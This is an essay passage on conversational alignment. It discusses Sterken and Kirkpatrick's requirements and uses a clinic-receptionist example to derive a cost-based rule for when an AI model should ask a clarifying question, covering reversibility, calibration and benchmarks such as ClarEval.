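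In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) list eleven things a model would have to do to converse as people do. These include keeping track of the common ground, accepting corrections without making the user start again, noticing when the conversation has gone wrong and saying so, and letting the user find out how it has understood her. They argue that current models fall well short of this and may be unable to achieve it fully.

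One reason Sterken and Kirkpatrick give is that a model lacks the shared surroundings and immediate feedback that people rely on, so the user has to describe the situation in the same message as the request. Another reason concerns memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so the start of a long conversation may drop out, and the model may then have no way to tell who "he" is. If it keeps everything, it may confuse separate matters, such as a software fault the user reported earlier and the bill she is asking about now. They also say that models treat the opening prompt as a fixed frame for everything that follows.

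The experiment that split requests into pieces gives this last claim some support, since models did stick to their early answers, but the claim is too strong as a general one. GPT-5.6 Luna could hardly have gone from 6% to 49% by questioning the client if it couldn't revise its first idea of the job. Sterken and Kirkpatrick's practical suggestions don't depend on the stronger claim. They would like models to point out contradictory instructions, and users to be able to ask "What do you think my goal is here?"

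To check whom a user means, the model needs a description that differs from the user's and that the user can recognise. In another of their examples, John thinks Jones murdered Smith, and Mary thinks Brown did. They can talk about "the murderer of Smith" for some time without noticing that they mean different men. Similarly, if the model asked the receptionist, "Shall I cancel the appointment of the patient who rang first?", she would see her own words and say yes. The model might then cancel Mrs Lind's appointment when the receptionist meant Mr Okafor's. "Shall I cancel patient 4473's appointment?" would be no better, because she doesn't know the number. The model could instead ask, "Mr Okafor, Thursday at 10.20?"

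### When to ask

Asking takes time, and an assistant that checks everything is hardly worth having. Consider the receptionist's instruction about the patient who rang first, and suppose the model thinks she probably means Mr Okafor. Let *p* be the probability that this reading is right, *C* the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and *q* the cost of a question. If the model acts, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it asks, the cost is *q*. So it should ask when

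(1 − *p*) × *C* > *q*.

Suppose the clinic would spend 40 minutes apologising and rearranging if the model cancelled the wrong appointment, and the receptionist would spend one minute answering a question. If *p* is 0.85, acting without asking wastes 0.15 × 40 = 6 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If *p* is 0.99, it wastes 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 minutes, so the model should go ahead. Asking and acting take the same time on average when *p* is 0.975. Developers tell their models to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but the decision must also depend on how serious a mistake would be. A 95% chance of being right is enough for choosing a font but not for cancelling this appointment.

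For the same reason, the model needn't ask about every difference in meaning. With "Send Mrs Lind that leaflet", the same action was right on either reading, so *C* was zero and no question could have been worth asking. The rule is about what the model should do, so two ways of thinking of Mr Okafor matter only if they might lead to different bookings.

The time lost to a mistake or a question is rarely as fixed as in the example. If the model reports "I've cancelled Mr Okafor's appointment at 10.20" and the receptionist can undo this at once, she may lose two minutes to a mistake instead of forty. Acting at *p* = 0.85 then loses her 0.3 minutes on average, and the model should act and tell her. Mistakes do more harm when other work depends on them. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that a missing requirement usually has only local effects when an agent is changing part of an existing program,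 but can affect the whole design when the agent is building a program from scratch. Questions also become more of a burden when there are too many. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents, marks them down for redundant questions, arguing that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

When the model acts, the simple rule also has it follow the most likely reading, even if following another would do less harm on average. Suppose the receptionist writes "Take Mr Hale's record off the list", and there is a 60% chance that she wants the record deleted and a 40% chance that she only wants it hidden. If a wrong deletion takes ten hours to put right and a wrong hiding takes one minute, the average time lost is 240 minutes for deleting and 0.6 minutes for hiding. The model should hide the record and tell her that it has done so, although she probably wanted it deleted.

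Most importantly, the rule assumes that *p* is well *calibrated*, which means that readings the model gives a probability of 0.85 are right about 85% of the time. If the model estimates 0.99 when the true figure is 0.85, it will go ahead without asking and lose an average of six minutes on each such request, when asking would have taken one. Mo and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions makes them overconfident. They had models translate Chinese sentences into English several times and measured how much the translations varied in meaning. The meaning varied more when the sentence was ambiguous, as it should, but it varied less in models with this training than in models without it. Their evidence comes from translations by fairly small models, so we can't infer from it how well the clinic's model would estimate the chance that the receptionist means Mr Okafor. The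 clinic could find out by having the model record its estimates for a few hundred requests and comparing them with what she says she meant.

The rule also assumes that a question would settle the matter. Suppose it does so only with probability *r*, and otherwise the model has to act on its best guess. Then the expected loss from asking is *q* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the model should ask only when *r* × (1 − *p*) × *C* > *q*. With *p* = 0.85 and the original values of *q* and *C*, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one in six chance of settling the matter.

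The owner of the online shop would fail this test. If the agent had asked whether the payments had failed, the owner would most likely have said yes, which would have misled the agent. The agent should have checked the payment records instead, which may take only seconds. Likewise, the clinic's model should read the phone log before it interrupts the receptionist.

A question may be worth a minute of her time even if she can't answer it at once. If she has promised Mr Okafor a slot that the clinic owes to Mrs Lind, she may not realise she has to choose between the two promises until she reads the model's question.
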